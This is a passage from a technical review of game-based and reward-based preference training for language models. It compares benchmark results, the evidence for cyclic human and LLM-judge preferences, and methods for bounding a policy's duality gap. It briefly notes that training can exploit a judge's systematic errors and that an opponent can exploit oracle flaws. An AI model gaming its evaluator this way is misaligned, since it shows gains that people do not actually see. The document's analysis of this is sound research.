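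Starting from the same model, iterative DPO scored 28.5 on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds in the INPO paper and 28.3 after five in the ONPO paper. SPPO rose from 32.8 in the first paper to 38.5 in the second. Iterative DPO's lack of improvement could reflect a real limit of the method, or its settings could have been wrong for longer training. Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO took a different 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 27.3 to 83.1 on this benchmark. They also used a different reward model, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but DPO can clearly score well above 28.

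Wang and colleagues compared MPO with PPO and iterative DPO at mostly default settings. MPO applies its KL penalty as a term in the loss. They also tried a theoretically equivalent version that subtracts the penalty from the reward, as standard reward-based training does. After three rounds, the average safety cost was −11.4 with the penalty in the loss and −4.8 with it in the reward. Some of MPO's lead over PPO may therefore come from where the penalty is applied.

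Liu and colleagues did better on this point, searching the same range of settings for DPO, IPO and INPO. But their DPO baseline made one pass over answers from the starting model, while COMAL made three passes and generated new answers throughout. A fair test would give an online reward-based method the same prompts, judge, compute and tuning budget. The tuning budget matters because changing the step size in the DENPO experiment moved INPO's score by more than 20 points.

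### How often are preferences cyclic?

Noise alone can make a consistent judge look cyclic. Suppose a judge has a consistent ranking of three responses, but in each pair picks the one it ranks higher only with probability $p$, independently each time. Its three verdicts then form a cycle with probability $p(1-p)$, which is 9% when $p$ is 90%, 21% when $p$ is 70%, and 25% when the judge guesses at random. Cycle rates based on single verdicts therefore overstate how often the underlying preferences are cyclic.

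The INPO and COMAL papers cite psychology experiments from 1954 and 1969 on circular preferences in individuals. In the 1954 experiment, Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Seventeen (27%) preferred the most intelligent to the best-looking, the best-looking to the richest, and the richest to the most intelligent. Guessing would produce almost as many circular choices, but about half would run in the opposite direction, and all 17 ran in the same direction. Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment with gambles also found circular choices, but he had selected participants who seemed prone to them, so his results don't show how common they are in general. Neither experiment asked people to judge text.

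May's pooled results also formed a cycle. The students preferred the most intelligent partner to the best-looking by 39 to 23, the best-looking to the richest by 57 to 5, and the richest to the most intelligent by 33 to 29. This cycle came from the 17 students whose individual choices were cyclic, rather than from disagreement among students with consistent rankings. Without those 17, the majority has a consistent ranking, with the best-looking partner first.

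Disagreement among raters can by itself make majority preferences cyclic. If a large group of raters ranked three options at random, majority preferences would form a cycle about 9% of the time. With ten options, there would be no overall majority winner about half the time. Shared tastes usually lower these rates. In Chen and colleagues' simulation from human ratings, cyclic preference tables were far rarer than strongly consistent ones, even though the method created some of the cycles artificially. On this limited evidence, pooled human preferences about text are occasionally cyclic but mostly consistent.

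Language-model judges sometimes give non-transitive verdicts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found them from GPT-4 Turbo in all four of its test scenarios, generally more often when the competing models were closer in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more of them, at about the same rate in every scenario, which the paper attributes to the model's inability to tell good outputs from bad. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier work tried six prompt templates to reduce the problem, with limited success.

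These findings suggest that many of the cycles come from the judge's weaknesses, not from real cyclic preferences that training should respect. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer intransitive verdicts from GPT-4o than from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Scoring responses one at a time also produced negligible intransitivity compared with pairwise ranking, even with scoring methods that can express cycles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) counts cycles separately for each document, which could help identify the prompts on which a judge's verdicts are unreliable.

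### Would a good reward model lose much?

The argument for the game depends on people having diverse preferences. Liu and colleagues use the example of how best to spend a Sunday: groups of users might prefer going outdoors to reading, reading to television, and television to going outdoors. Munos and colleagues make the same point with three types of rater. If such prompts are common, a reward model will sometimes pick an answer that most people would reject in favor of another.

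In May's data, the best-looking partner beats the richest so heavily that a Bradley-Terry model would rank the best-looking first if all three partners appeared equally often in the training data. But the best-looking partner loses to the most intelligent 63% of the time. The Nash policy would choose the most intelligent 72% of the time, the richest 22% and the best-looking 6%. Always choosing the most intelligent would be nearly as safe, since that choice would lose at most 53% of the time, to the richest. A cycle does little harm when at least one option never loses by much, and cycles among nearly equal responses usually have small margins.

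The opposing view is that a reward model fitted to good data captures most of what matters. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model on the same data. On RewardBench, the preference model led by 1.9 points on safety, 1.6 on reasoning and 0.6 on difficult chat, and trailed by 1.3 on ordinary chat. These differences are much smaller than the 7 points on reasoning that Ye and colleagues found, which suggests that the advantage depends partly on how well the developers trained the reward model. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also argues that transitivity is generally desirable in a judge when no curated set of intransitive human preferences is available.

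*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) compares training with a preference model that can express cycles to training with a Bradley-Terry reward model, using both SPPO and its own method. The preference model leads to higher AlpacaEval 2 win rates, which supports using pairwise judges. But RewardBench and AlpacaEval mostly test ordinary accuracy, so better results on them don't mean that cycles were the reason. A researcher could test this by selecting prompts on which repeated human verdicts form a cycle and checking whether the game's advantage is larger on those prompts than on others.

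The case for pairwise judges is currently stronger than the case that preference cycles are common enough to require game-based training. Such training might still be worthwhile for its stable updates, but reward-based methods can use those too.

### Larger models and human raters

The INPO and ONPO papers list scores for models of 70 billion parameters and more only as reference points, so those scores don't show how the methods would work at that size. Even two models of similar size can give different results. ONPO led INPO on Arena-Hard by 4.4 points with Mistral but trailed it by 0.6 with Llama.

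Extensive earlier training may make the methods harder to apply. In Liu and colleagues' long runs, INPO and iterative IPO broke down with Llama 3 Instruct but not with Qwen2.5. They attribute this to Llama's extensive earlier training, whereas they had only fine-tuned Qwen on example answers. If they are right, the most heavily trained commercial models would need smaller steps and have less room to improve.

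Judging also gets harder as models improve. In these experiments, GPT-4 judged models much weaker than itself. A stronger policy produces good answers more consistently, so the differences between answers are smaller, and GPT-4 Turbo was less consistent when the competing models were close in quality. Such a judge's errors could add cycles to the preference game, and the Nash policy would reflect those errors. However, a larger model may produce good answers more often from the start, which would make missed responses less of a problem.

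Training on human comparisons is feasible at a much larger scale. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes six rounds of post-training with human preference data and DPO on models of up to 405 billion parameters. That training was reward-based, but a game-based method could use the same kind of data.

Random errors by an automatic judge make a real gain look smaller. If people prefer the new model 60% of the time and the judge gets a random fifth of the comparisons wrong, the measured win rate is 56%. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because training can exploit them and produce a gain that people don't see.

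Checking whether the gains hold with real people would take far less of their time than having them supply the training verdicts. About 800 independent comparisons are enough to detect a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level. At a minute each, they would take roughly 13 hours, while DENPO's 480,000 training verdicts would take 8,000. Detecting a 52% win rate would take about 4,900 comparisons.

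### Training an opponent to beat the final policy

Even a perfect human evaluation against a few known models would not measure the duality gap, which depends on the best possible opponent. For a single prompt, that opponent's payoff has an exact formula:

$$\max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1, \pi) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\beta}\right] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

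Rare responses dominate the average in the formula, so samples from the reference policy may not be enough to estimate it. At β = 0.0025, a response that wins 60% of the time counts $e^{40}$ times as much as one that wins 50%. An error of two percentage points in a win rate changes its weight by a factor of about 3,000. In the three-response game where INPO gets stuck, with β = 0.02, a sample of 100,000 reference responses would miss the winning one about 69% of the time. The estimated gap would then be close to zero, even though the true gap is 0.5.

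Researchers can instead freeze the final policy and train a second model to beat it as often as possible. Because the policy is frozen, each response has a fixed expected win rate against it, which can serve as an ordinary reward. This removes the circling that makes self-play difficult. Based on the compute Nan and colleagues measured for INPO, three rounds would take about 22 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model.

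If an opponent beats a policy in a fraction $q$ of comparisons on new prompts, the policy's duality gap in the unpenalized game is at least $2(q - \tfrac12)$. Published win rates therefore give lower bounds for the losing models. COMAL's 64.2% win rate against INPO means that INPO's Llama policy has a gap of at least 0.28 under their shared oracle. COMAL's wins over iterative IPO and one pass of DPO give bounds of 0.20 and 0.57 for those policies. None of the compared policies was trained to beat COMAL, and none did, so these results give no useful bound on its gap.

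The opponent's winning responses would also show what kind of weakness it had found. If people agree that these responses are better, the policy missed good answers. If people disagree, the opponent has exploited a flaw in the oracle. If the opponent loses to a third policy that the original can beat, the three policies form a cycle. The opponent can win without being a better model overall. In Wang and colleagues' safety experiment, training against a fixed opponent gave much worse results than self-play, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the starting model only 30% of the time. They describe this as overfitting to the opponent.

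A failed attack would be weaker evidence, because the opponent also has to explore. If it starts from the reference policy and samples only its own responses, it can miss the same rare answers the original training missed. Several attacks from different starting points, including a model from another family, would be a more convincing test.
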